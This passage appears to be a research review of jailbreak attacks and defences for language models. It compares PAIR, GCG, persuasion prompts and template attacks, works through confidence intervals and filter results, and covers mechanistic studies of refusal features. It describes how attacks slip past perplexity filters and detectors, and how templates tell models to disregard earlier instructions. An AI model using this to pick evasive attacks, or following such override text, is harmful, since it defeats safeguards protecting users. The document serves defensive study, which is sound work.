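Each cell for PAIR and GCG rests on 50 requests, so even a perfect score leaves room for a fair number of failures. Suppose the true success rate is q. The chance of seeing no successes in 50 requests is (1 − q)^50, which drops to 2.5% when q is about 7%. A result of 0 out of 50 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. These are the intervals for every defended result in the table:

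| Successful requests out of 50 | ASR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% to 11% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.5% to 14% |
| 3 | 6% | 1% to 17% |
| 4 | 8% | 2% to 19% |
| 7 | 14% | 6% to 27% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% to 34% |

The biggest drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The tuned summariser cut PAIR's ASR on GPT-4 from 54% (39% to 68%) to 6%. GCG's ASR on GPT-3.5 fell from 86% (73% to 94%) to 8% or less with every defence.

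The system prompt's results on Llama-2 are less certain, because the intervals before and after overlap for both attacks. PAIR's success rate fell from 30% (18% to 45%) to 14% (6% to 27%), and GCG's from 16% (7% to 29%) to 4% (0.5% to 14%). The same 50 requests were used with and without the prompt, so a request-by-request comparison would be more precise, but the published tables contain only totals.

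Relative reductions are uncertain too, because the success rates with and without the defence both come from small samples. The tuned summariser's 89% reduction of PAIR on GPT-4 has an approximate 95% interval of 66% to 96%. The reduction is clearly large, but the defence could be stopping anywhere from two thirds of PAIR's successes to nearly all of them.

The data also can't reliably rank the defences against PAIR on GPT-3.5, where the system prompt let through no requests, the tuned summariser three and the base summariser four. Zeng and colleagues write that the tuned summariser brought the success rates of PAIR and GCG "below 8%", although GCG's rate on GPT-3.5 was exactly 8%. This discrepancy is trivial compared with the interval for that result, which runs up to 19%.

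These intervals account only for the uncertainty from testing a sample of similar requests. They don't apply to other kinds of harmful request, and they don't account for the different prompts that another run of PAIR would produce.

### Whether the attacks met the defences in advance

Zeng and colleagues do not state whether they replayed their PAIR prompts against the defended models or ran PAIR again with each defence in place. They say that the PAPs in their tests of existing defences came from their earlier attack experiment, but they do not give the source of the PAIR and GCG prompts. They do not clarify this in their August 2024 version either.

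The repository that Zeng and colleagues released contains the list of persuasion techniques and code for writing PAPs with an ordinary model, but nothing for running the defence experiments. They explain on their project page that they are withholding the trained paraphraser and related code to prevent misuse. In October 2024, they made their jailbreak data easier to obtain because the attack had become less effective, but the published description of that data doesn't resolve the question about PAIR either.

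The GCG strings used on the two GPT models were optimised on open models and reused, because OpenAI did not provide gradients. On Llama-2, the researchers could have optimised new strings with the cautious system prompt in place. Doing the same with a summariser would have been much harder, because a separate OpenAI model would have summarised the prompt before it reached the target.

Whether the researchers reran the attack or replayed old prompts matters most for PAIR. With the tuned summariser, PAIR's ASR on GPT-4 was 6%, or three of the 50 requests. If they ran PAIR afresh, the attacker had up to 120 queries and feedback from the defended system, so 6% would be an impressive result for the defence. If they replayed prompts written for an undefended GPT-4, the result means only that most of those prompts stopped working once a summariser had rewritten them. A good defence would lower the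 ASRs in both cases, so they can't show which test was run. Until someone establishes that, the weaker interpretation is safer.

### What the Masterkey test was

The Masterkey result comes from a separate experiment on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Instant (which Zeng and colleagues call Claude-1) and Claude-2. PAPs had not worked on either model in three trials, so there were no successful persuasion attacks for a defence to stop. To show that a model can resist persuasion and still have other weaknesses, the researchers used hand-written templates that build an imaginary scene around the harmful question.

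They started with 77 public templates, the same collection that GPTFuzzer uses, and inserted each of their 50 requests into each template. This gave 3,850 attempts per model. They then made two sets of variants:

- For the GPTFuzzer set, they altered each template three times with randomly chosen operations from GPTFuzzer.
- For the Masterkey set, they gave ChatGPT the rewriting prompt from the Masterkey paper and asked for three rewordings of each template.

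Each set contained 231 templates, which with 50 requests apiece made 11,550 attempts per model. The only defence they tested was the tuned summariser.

| Templates | Attempts per model | Successes on Claude-1 | Successes on Claude-2 | Either model with tuned summariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,850 | 16 (0.4%) | 376 (9.8%) | 0 |
| GPTFuzzer variants | 11,550 | 9 (0.1%) | 473 (4.1%) | 0 |
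| Masterkey variants | 11,550 | 44 (0.4%) | 420 (3.6%) | 0 |

Without a defence, Claude-1 gave harmful answers to 69 attempts using these templates, and Claude-2 to 1,269. With the summariser, neither model gave any, even though the summariser's harmful training examples were all PAPs.

However, this was not a test of the full Masterkey framework. The rewriting prompt only enlarges the training data for Masterkey's own model, in the first of three stages. Deng and colleagues measured how much the rest of the process matters by having several models reword the same 85 templates. These are the averages over the four chatbots they attacked:

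| Who reworded the templates | Average success rate per query |
|---|---|
| Nobody (original templates) | 7.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 | 11.5% |
| Masterkey's trained model | 21.6% |

Zeng and colleagues only asked ChatGPT for rewordings, which is much closer to the middle two rows than to the last. The rewording may even have weakened the attack, since in their tests on Claude-2 the reworded templates succeeded on 3.6% of attempts, compared with 9.8% for the originals. Deng and colleagues found that Masterkey became less effective when they left out either the fine-tuning or the stage that rewards successful prompts, and the Claude experiment included neither.

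The GPTFuzzer row has a similar limitation. It uses three random changes to each template, which omits how GPTFuzzer chooses which template to alter next. Yu and colleagues describe both that choice and the alterations themselves as pivotal.

These templates were also fairly easy for a summariser to handle because they normally contain the harmful question word for word, whereas a PAP often softens it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that GPTFuzzer leaves the question unchanged, so a defender might be able to block its prompts by matching keywords. The full Masterkey framework can disguise the question to get past content filters. Zeng and colleagues don't mention doing this in their test, so the summariser probably never had to recover a disguised question.

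Zeng and colleagues' code notes list Masterkey among the attacks that their defences protect against. It would be more accurate to say that one of the three defences stopped public templates, and simple variants of them, on two Claude models from 2023. Readers of the 2024 conference version could easily miss the difference, because it leaves out the account of how the team made the variants.

Unlike the PAIR and GCG tests, the experiment also has no results for the base summariser, so we cannot tell whether training on PAPs contributed anything. The PAIR and GCG defence tests used Llama-2 and the GPT models, so no single model has been tested with a defence against both persuasion and templates.

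The tuned summariser lowered Claude-1's MT-Bench score from 8.31 to 6.04 and Claude-2's from 8.10 to 6.03. Each model lost roughly a quarter of its score, about the same as GPT-4. For Claude-1, the protection isn't worth that loss, since the undefended model had given harmful answers to only about 0.3% of all the template attempts.

### Why 11,550 attempts are not 11,550 tests

The 11,550 Masterkey attempts are far from independent, because all of them combine the same 50 requests with rewordings of the same 77 templates. A summariser that can strip one template from one request can probably strip it from the other 49. Zero successes therefore don't show that the true success rate is below about 0.03%, as they would if the attempts were independent.

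A more cautious calculation counts templates or requests instead of attempts. No rewording of any of the 77 original templates succeeded, but up to about 5% of similar templates could still get through at least once. None of the 50 requests succeeded either, so the upper limit for similar requests is 7%, the same as for a zero in the PAIR and GCG table.

Even these limits may be too optimistic, because many of the templates may never have worked on Claude. Deng and colleagues found signs that a few very effective prompts accounted for much of Masterkey's success. Zeng and colleagues report only the total successes, so the number of effective templates is unknown. The original templates' 376 successes on Claude-2, for example, could have come from just eight templates that each worked on 47 requests. In that case, the summariser would have been tested on only eight original templates that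 could break Claude-2, and stopping all eight is compatible with a failure rate of up to 37% on other effective templates. On Claude-1, a single reworded template that worked on 44 requests could account for the entire Masterkey result.

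## Later tests of prompts, rewriters and filters across attack families

Zeng and colleagues' three defences leave the target model unchanged and either add a sentence to the system prompt or use a second model to rewrite the user's message. Other researchers have since tested many similar defences, as well as filters that block suspicious prompts. Few of these tests include persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs), but several use PAIR, GCG and hand-written templates against the same defence. PAIR is usually the hardest of these three attacks to stop.

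### Reminders and warnings in the system prompt

A self-reminder is a short text, placed before and after the user's message, that tells the model to answer responsibly. Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, tested one on GPT-3.5 with 390 forbidden questions, trying 24 hand-written jailbreaks and up to 25 PAIR attempts on each question. The self-reminder lowered the attack success rate of the hand-written jailbreaks from 51.3% to 35.9%, a relative reduction of 30%. PAIR's success rate fell only from 72.8% to 67.2%, a relative reduction of about 8%.

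PAIR's higher starting point explains some of this gap. With the earlier correction for repeated attempts, the reductions are about 38% for the hand-written jailbreaks and 14% for PAIR. Takemoto suggests that hand-written jailbreaks contain conspicuous text that triggers the reminder, whereas PAIR's finished prompts are simpler and show little sign of an attack.

A larger comparison, *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), did not find the same contrast. It tested self-reminders against 16 attacks on up to nine models, and every attack's success rate fell by 3 to 9 percentage points. PAIR fell from 64% to 57% and Masterkey from 56% to 50%, both relative reductions of about 11%. The advantage against hand-written jailbreaks may therefore be particular to GPT-3.5 or to the prompts Takemoto used.

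*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests the later defence most similar to Zeng and colleagues' system prompt. The study concerns persona prompts, which tell a model what character to adopt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to combine and alter personas, keeping those that produced the fewest refusals. One of their defences adds a sentence almost identical to Zeng and colleagues', except that it warns the model against adopting a bad persona instead of against being persuaded. The table shows how often each model refused.

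| Model | Harmful prompts from | No persona | Persona | Persona and defensive sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | AdvBench | 98.7% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | TrustLLM | 84.8% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 99.2% | 0.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | TrustLLM | 90.9% | 2.2% | 18.8% |

The sentence did almost nothing for GPT-4o-mini, but on GPT-4o it restored about half of the lost refusals on AdvBench and a fifth on TrustLLM. Zeng and colleagues' original sentence also worked much better on one model than another.

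These are refusal rates, and a model can avoid refusing without giving a harmful answer. On AdvBench, the persona cut GPT-4o's refusals from 99.2% to 0.8%, but harmful answers rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%. The defensive sentence therefore had very few harmful answers to prevent. It would have been more useful to test the defence against the persona combined with PAPs, which obtained harmful answers to 71.2% of AdvBench requests on GPT-4o, compared with 54.6% for PAPs alone. Zhang and colleagues report defence results only for the persona by itself.

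### A defensive prompt tuned against several attacks

Instead of writing a warning by hand, a developer can search for one. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, use GCG's search method to find a string of 20 tokens that makes refusal more likely. The developer adds this string after every user message. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) alternates between two steps:

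1. With the current string in place, it applies several jailbreaks to each harmful request and keeps the one that makes a harmful reply most probable.
2. It swaps one token in the defensive string, choosing the swap that makes a safe reply most probable out of those it tries.

The second step runs 500 times, and the first repeats after every 50 of those runs, so the string is always tuned against an attack that does well against a recent version of it. Zhou and colleagues tuned the string on Llama-2 with 25 AdvBench requests and three attacks (GCG, PAIR and hand-written jailbreaks), then reused it on other models.

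On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the string worked very well against two of those three attacks, cutting PAIR's ASR on GPT-4 from 50% to 6% and GCG's to 0% on all six models. It was much less effective against hand-written jailbreaks on Vicuna, where it cut ASR only from 79% to 70%, while rephrasing the prompts cut it to 15%.

The test of transfer used HarmBench, a larger set of 400 requests, with six attacks. Four of these played no part in the tuning:

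- PAP.
- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), a relative of PAIR that explores several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones.
- AutoDAN, which evolves new jailbreaks from hand-written templates.
- An attack that shows the model examples of harmful answers.

Zhou and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that RPO transfers to every attack on HarmBench and is "universally effective" for harmful queries. The last two columns below are calculated from their results for the four held-out attacks.

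| Model | PAIR (used in tuning) | TAP | PAP | Average of the held-out attacks | Relative reduction in that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 9.4% → 5.0% | 9.1% → 7.8% | 2.7% → 0% | 4.2% → 2.0% | 54% |
| Vicuna | 50.3% → 32.5% | 53.6% → 37.2% | 20.1% → 17.7% | 43.0% → 31.9% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.3% → 29.4% | 38.9% → 33.0% | 11.3% → 10.0% | 21.1% → 18.0% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 33.8% → 31.2% | 37.6% → 35.8% | 11.6% → 10.9% | 14.8% → 13.5% | 9% |

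Almost every attack success rate fell, but on GPT-4 the rates for held-out attacks fell by an average of only 1.3 percentage points. The paper reports an average reduction of 3.5 points on GPT-4, and nearly two thirds of that comes from GCG, which was used in the tuning. Transfer was strongest on Llama-2, the model that Zhou and colleagues used to tune the string.

Unfamiliar attacks can't fully explain the results, because PAIR was also in the tuning set. On GPT-4, RPO removed 88% of PAIR's successes in JailbreakBench but only 8% in HarmBench. The two benchmarks use different requests and judges, and Zhou and colleagues point out that HarmBench covers topics missing from the tuning data, such as copyright infringement. Whatever the reason, a defence's result against an attack on one benchmark can be a poor guide to its result against the same attack on another.

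RPO lowered GPT-4's MT-Bench score only from 9.32 to 9.20, a much smaller loss than Zeng and colleagues' summarisers caused.

### Rewriters that look for the request behind the prompt

Like the summarisers, two defences from 2024 try to uncover what the user is really asking for. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (2024) describes one of them, *backtranslation*, in which the target first answers the prompt as usual. A language model then infers what request could have led to that answer, and the target receives the inferred request as a new prompt. If the target refuses it, the user gets a refusal too.

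In the paper's example, a PAIR prompt against GPT-3.5 tells an elaborate story about a criminal mastermind, and backtranslation reduces it to a one-line instruction to steal from a high-value target. Working from the model's answer may have an advantage over summarising the prompt, because the attacker has less control over the answer. But the defence still depends on the target model refusing plain requests.

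*Intention analysis* keeps the original prompt. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024), the model first states the essential intention behind the user's message, then answers the message using that analysis and an instruction about how to respond. The paper reports consistent safety gains across jailbreak benchmarks and models.

*Reactivating Alignment* tested intention analysis on Qwen-2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it did poorly against the template-based attacks AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer despite good results elsewhere. Templates often tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions and play a role. In one failure, the request to analyse the user's intention came first, and the template then told the model to disregard that request.

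Zeng and colleagues found the reverse on the Claude models, where their tuned summariser stopped every template. Fine-tuning may have helped, since a model trained only to summarise might be harder to distract than one following an instruction in its prompt. Their base summariser also relies on an instruction, so running it on the same templates would have helped test this explanation.

Rahman and Harris (2025), in *Summary the Savior*, also summarise prompts, but the summary never reaches the target. Their system has three parts:

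- A fine-tuned Llama-2 model extracts harmful keywords from the prompt.
- A second fine-tuned Llama-2 model uses those keywords to write a summary that focuses on possible harm.
- A classifier labels the summary harmful, harmless or ambiguous.

The system blocks harmful prompts and lets harmless ones through. It passes ambiguous prompts to the target model unchanged, with a warning to be careful. This makes it more like a filter than Zeng and colleagues' summarisers are, and harmless requests keep their details.

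Rahman and Harris tested the defence on Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4 against PAIR, GCG, hand-written jailbreaks and random search (an attack that tries many small changes to a prompt). The attack success rate was 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack and model. The exception was PAIR on Vicuna, where it fell from 69% to 22%.

Only seven of the 12 combinations are informative, because three had an ASR of 0% without any defence and GCG started at only 3% on Llama-2 and 4% on GPT-4. Rahman and Harris also used one judge for the undefended models and another for the defended ones, so the change of judge could account for some of each reduction. Their training data drew on collections of hand-written jailbreaks and on JailbreakBench, the source of the test attacks, so the experiment doesn't establish transfer to held-out families. It also did not include PAPs.

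PAIR prompts ended up most often in the ambiguous class, where the outcome depends on the target. Among these ambiguous prompts, the warning lowered PAIR's ASR from 76% to 0% on GPT-4, but only from 100% to 29% on Vicuna. Blocking all ambiguous prompts would have stopped these attacks, but it would also have raised the refusal rate on 200 mostly harmless prompts from 3% to 9% for Vicuna and from 7% to 12% for Llama-2.

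### Why filters stop GCG more easily than PAIR

Two teams used JailbreakBench to test a perplexity filter and SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt. They measured these attack success rates (ASRs) on Vicuna.

| Attack | Tested by | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Zhou and colleagues | 58% | 1% | 1% |
| GCG | Rahman and Harris | 80% | 3% | 4% |
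| PAIR | Zhou and colleagues | 82% | 81% | 47% |
| PAIR | Rahman and Harris | 69% | 69% | 55% |
| Hand-written | Zhou and colleagues | 79% | 79% | 64% |
| Hand-written | Rahman and Harris | 90% | 90% | 73% |

Perplexity filters miss both PAIR prompts and PAPs because the text reads normally. Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, measured average perplexities of about 15,900 for GCG prompts, 45 for PAIR and 27 for PAPs. Plain harmful requests followed by the words "Sure, here's" scored 53. A cut-off low enough to catch PAIR or PAPs would therefore also block much ordinary text.

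In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the perplexity filter lowered PAIR's ASR on GPT-3.5 from 76% to 15% but barely affected PAIR on Vicuna. The GPT-3.5 result is unexpected because fluent prompts should pass the filter whatever the target is. Something else about the GPT-3.5 runs probably differed.

SmoothLLM does better against PAIR than a perplexity filter, but it still lets through many attacks. It combines the outcomes for the altered copies by majority vote, which magnifies the difference between fragile and sturdy prompts. Suppose it makes nine copies and each one independently still jailbreaks the target with probability a. The attack wins the vote if at least five copies succeed:

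P(attack wins) = Σ C(9, k) × a^k × (1 − a)^(9 − k), for k = 5 to 9

The attack succeeds only about 0.1% of the time if a is 0.1, as it might be for a GCG string, but 98% of the time if a is 0.8, as it might be for a readable PAIR prompt. In the second case, the vote makes the defence worse than using a single altered copy. These values of a are invented, but the calculation shows how SmoothLLM can nearly eliminate GCG while most successful PAIR attacks still work.

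### Eight defences against the same attacks

The broadest of these comparisons is Chu and colleagues' *JailbreakRadar*. They ran 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions, and tested 16 of the attacks against eight defences. The defences were self-reminders, a perplexity filter and six detectors:

- OpenAI's moderation classifier.
- Erase-and-check, which deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains.
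- Three versions of Llama Guard, a language model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe.
- Prompt-Guard, a much smaller Meta classifier that looks for jailbreaks.

They applied each defence separately and then all eight together. The table gives average ASRs for a selection.

| Attack | None | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masterkey | 56% | 56% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
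| GPTFuzzer | 58% | 58% | 1% | 18% | 0% |
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |

The paper's headline finding is that PAIR and TAP kept attack success rates above 15% against all eight defences together. No single defence brought PAIR's rate below 33%. But Prompt-Guard alone stopped nearly every attack that starts from hand-written templates. Chu and colleagues explain that these attacks reuse patterns from a small set of originals, so a detector can recognise them, whereas PAIR and TAP write more varied and natural prompts from scratch.

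Zeng and colleagues' tuned summariser scored perfectly against Masterkey-style rewordings, but this is weaker evidence of transfer than it seemed, because a small classifier can match that score and still let through most PAIR attacks. Zeng and colleagues' results against PAIR are more informative. PAPs, like PAIR attacks, don't start from jailbreak templates, so they may be similarly hard for detectors to recognise, but Chu and colleagues' 17 attacks don't include them.

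Combining all eight defences helped less than their separate results would suggest. If each had blocked its usual share of PAIR's successes independently of the others, the ASR would have fallen to about 5%, but it was 16%. For TAP, the expected ASR was 9% and the actual ASR was 19%. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over several models, but it suggests that the defences tend to miss the same prompts.

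The 16% may also overstate what PAIR achieved, because some of its remaining successes are probably questions that the models would have answered anyway. Without any jailbreak or defence, the models answered an average of 42% of the forbidden questions, including most of those on political campaigning and adult content. Chu and colleagues measured the defences by ASR and by the share of jailbreaks that got past them. They did not measure how many harmless prompts eight defences would block together.

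### Persuasion on newer models

Safety training has changed since Zeng and colleagues' experiments, so newer models may need less outside protection. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Its static attacks made fixed changes to a request, such as encoding it or inserting it into a role-play template. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

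| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Static | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

These rates are far below the 92% that PAPs reached on GPT-4 in 2024, but that test allowed up to 400 versions of each request. Franco's PAP figures come from one attempt per request. They show that a single persuasive prompt rarely works on these models, but they don't measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

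The results also suggest that resistance to persuasion and resistance to repeated search can change separately. PAP's success rate was about 18 times as high on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, while TAP's was less than twice as high. Part of the TAP difference came from Fable 5 giving no reply more often. Among attempts that received a reply, TAP succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, compared with 0.7% and 9.5% for PAP.

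Franco used a different attacker model for the Fable 5.1 tests, which could have improved the persuasive prompts. A stronger attacker would probably have raised TAP's success too, so it is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but the increase's exact size is uncertain. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring that a company may add to a public product.

There is less evidence on other companies' leading models. *ADVERSA* (2026) used an attacker model to hold five conversations with each target, and jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 in two, Gemini 3.1 Pro in one and GPT-5.2 in one. Both attacks on Opus succeeded in the first round because of how the attacker framed the request. Two successes in five conversations are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 85%, so the sample is too small to rank the models.

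Smaller open models remain easy to persuade. For *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 harmful questions with six persuasion techniques from Zeng and colleagues' list, translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, and tried each prompt once. Average ASRs were 78% on Qwen3-8B, 74% on Gemma3-4B, 70% on Sarvam-M, 69% on Llama-3.1-8B and 39% on Llama-3-Nanda-10B. English versions of the prompts averaged 66% across the five models. In a smaller test of questions about physical harm, GPT-4o-mini, a closed model from 2024, gave harmful answers to 46%.

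Low attack success rates in some languages may reflect a model's weak skills in those languages instead of better safety training. When Mondal and colleagues told a model to reply in English to Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, the attack success rate rose from 69% to 82%.

Neither Franco nor Mondal and colleagues tested a summariser or an anti-persuasion prompt, but the results in *IndicSafeEval* can be used to estimate the most a summariser could achieve. Compared with plain requests, persuasion raised the ASR by an average of 39 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, 32 on Gemma3-4B and 11 on Llama-3.1-8B. A summariser that perfectly recovered the plain request would therefore lower the ASR only to about 39% on Qwen, 42% on Gemma and 58% on Llama, the rates at which these models answer harmful questions asked directly.

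## Whether different jailbreaks work by the same mechanism

If all jailbreaks succeed for the same reason, a defence that addresses it should stop them all, including kinds its designers never studied. Researchers have proposed several possible shared causes, and each implies that different defences will transfer.

### Four explanations and their predictions

Zeng and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaking is a form of persuasion. They note that GCG also tries to elicit the reply "Sure", and write that its gibberish "may be seen as persuasive messages understandable to LLMs". If so, a model that learned to resist persuasion would also resist GCG, PAIR and role-play templates.

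A more modest explanation is that every jailbreak disguises a request that the model would refuse if it were stated plainly, and the disguises may have nothing else in common. A defence that removes the disguise should then work against many kinds of jailbreak, as the summarisers did, but this explanation gives no reason to expect the same of a warning about persuasion.

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed that jailbreaks work for two reasons. The first is competing objectives, where a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. A prompt that forbids the model to apologise exploits this conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model understands a request in a form that its safety training did not cover, such as another language or a question split into pieces. If they are right, a defence against one may do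 little against the other.

The last explanation is that jailbreaks of every kind might work by weakening the same signal inside the model. A safety-trained model may produce this signal when it reads a harmful request, and refuse when the signal is strong enough.

| Explanation | Defence that should transfer | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| All jailbreaks are persuasion | Making the model resist persuasion | A model that resists persuasion but not other jailbreaks |
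| All jailbreaks wrap a request the model would refuse | Recovering the plain request | Attacks that work although the target receives, and normally refuses, the plain request |
| There are two failure modes | A separate defence for each mode | Equally good transfer within and between modes |
| All jailbreaks weaken one signal | Protecting or restoring the signal | Attacks that work while the signal stays strong |

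These explanations can overlap. An emotional appeal could be persuasion, wrap a plain request and weaken an internal signal all at once.

### Steering a model away from a jailbreak

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a prompt as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each list is a vector, so it has a direction and a length. To find a direction that corresponds to some property of prompts, researchers often average the activations for prompts that have the property and subtract the average for prompts that lack it. They can then add the resulting steering vector to the model's activations, or subtract it from them, while the model runs and see how its behaviour changes.

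Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, made such a vector for each of several classes of jailbreak. They gave four open models harmful requests with and without the jailbreak text, recorded the activations at the end of the instruction in a middle layer, and averaged the differences:

jailbreak vector = average of (activation with jailbreak − activation without)

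They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.014 of zero. The similarities between jailbreak classes were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, which looks like strong evidence that the classes share something.

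However, unrelated jailbreaks could produce the same figure, because every vector starts from the same plain requests. Let p be the average activation for plain requests, and a and b the averages for two jailbreak classes. Suppose that, measured from the centre of the model's activations, all three have length L and are perpendicular to one another, so the two jailbreaks have nothing in common. The jailbreak vectors are a − p and b − p, and:

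(a − p) · (b − p) = a · b − a · p − p · b + p · p = L²

Each vector has length √2 × L, so their cosine similarity is L² ÷ 2L² = 0.5. Real activations will not fit these assumptions exactly, but a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 is not enough by itself to establish a common mechanism.

The steering results are more informative. For each class, Ball and colleagues picked 20 successful jailbreaks that they had not used to make the vectors. They subtracted each vector in turn from the model's activations and counted how many of the jailbreaks from all classes still worked. They also added vectors to the model's activations for plain harmful requests. The table shows the range across jailbreak vectors, with a random vector of the same length as a control.

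| Model | Subtracting a jailbreak vector: ASR | Subtracting a random vector: ASR | Adding a jailbreak vector: ASR | Adding a random vector: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0–13% | 66% | 34–83% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0–14% | 57% | 43–89% | 19% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0–0.4% | 61% | 27–93% | 0% |
| MPT-7B | 0–11% | 71% | 41–69% | 19% |

The researchers made a vector from GCG for three models, and on all three it stopped every jailbreak in the test, even though GCG's gibberish looks nothing like a role-play or a request for a poem. Vectors also worked across Wei and colleagues' two failure modes. For example, the vector from a prompt that forbids the usual refusal phrases stopped a jailbreak that splits the question into pieces.

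The random vector stopped between 29% and 43% of the jailbreaks, so disturbing the activations in any direction has some effect. On Qwen, the random vector reduced one role-play jailbreak's attack success rate to 30% partly by making the model produce fragments of text, whereas the jailbreak vectors usually led to an ordinary refusal.

Subtracting a − p is the same as adding p − a, so it moves the activations towards those for a plain harmful request, which the model refuses as it normally would. This does inside the model what a summariser does to the text. The result fits the idea that jailbreaks wrap requests the model would otherwise refuse at least as well as it fits the idea that they share a single mechanism.

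A useful control would be a vector made from extra text that does not jailbreak the model. Ball and colleagues had suitable prompts, including one that invites the model to apologise and add disclaimers, but made vectors only for jailbreaks that worked. If vectors made from such text also stopped jailbreaks, the component that the jailbreak vectors share would reflect the change from a plain request more than the evasion of the model's safety training.

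### Restoring and removing the refusal feature

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for a single mechanism. It builds on the refusal feature, which Arditi and colleagues identified in 2024. This feature is a direction in a model's activations, calculated as the average activation for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones. Removing it makes a model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

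The researchers examined successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and hand-written jailbreaks. All four attacks shifted the activations away from the refusal feature far more than chance would predict. The researchers then reran the prompts while holding the refusal feature at its average value for the original, unmodified requests. This stopped nearly all the attacks without making the models' answers less fluent.

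This is causal evidence that the attacks cannot succeed while the refusal feature stays at its normal strength. It is weaker evidence that they succeed for the same reason, because the refusal feature can make a model refuse even a harmless request, so restoring it should stop most jailbreaks however they work.

The second test used the feature in training. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) teaches a model to refuse plain harmful requests while the feature is missing for part of the time. If h is an activation and r is the refusal feature scaled to length 1, training replaces h with:

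h′ = h − (h · r) × r

This removes only the activation's component along r. The model must learn to recognise harmful requests from the remaining information. The feature can change as the model learns, so the procedure recalculates it every four training steps. The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 that only sound dangerous.

As a control, Yu, Do and colleagues trained other copies of each model on the same data without removing the feature. The table shows ASR on 400 requests before training, after this ordinary refusal training, and after ReFAT.

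| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10.4% → 4.9% → 7.6% | 41.1% → 13.5% → 5.8% | 28.7% → 5.1% → 5.2% |
| GCG | 27.1% → 28.3% → 13.3% | 63.5% → 57.5% → 16.6% | 61.4% → 54.7% → 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9% → 29.1% → 11.5% | 69.7% → 43.4% → 21.8% | 38.4% → 29.5% → 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% → 1.5% → 0.9% | 77.4% → 50.1% → 28.5% | 13.0% → 11.8% → 6.5% |
| Hand-written | 7.1% → 7.2% → 5.5% | 72.9% → 15.3% → 6.5% | 26.2% → 9.9% → 9.9% |

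AutoDAN and the hand-written jailbreaks did worse than plain requests on the original Llama and Gemma models, so those four results are little help in judging how to stop a jailbreak. In the other eight, ASR was between 43% and 79% lower after ReFAT than after ordinary refusal training. Removing the feature during training therefore protected the models against attacks that were not in the training data. The models answered about as many harmless but dangerous-sounding questions after ReFAT as after ordinary refusal training, so over-refusal doesn't explain this protection.

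In the control, ordinary refusal training cut the success of hand-written jailbreaks on Mistral by 79% but that of GCG by only 9%. This gap might mean that the two attacks don't depend on exactly the same weakness, but GCG could also just be stronger.

Some of the attacks that still worked after ReFAT look like mismatched generalisation. GCG strings sometimes led the trained Llama model to answer in Italian or in slang, and its answers were less safe in both. The instructions used to calculate the refusal feature were in standard English, so Yu, Do and colleagues recommend a more varied set of instructions. They did not test PAPs.

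### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The refusal feature is calculated from the difference between a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. Models refuse most of the harmful instructions and answer most of the harmless ones, so the feature could represent that an instruction is harmful, that the model should refuse it, or both. A jailbreak might affect only one of these.

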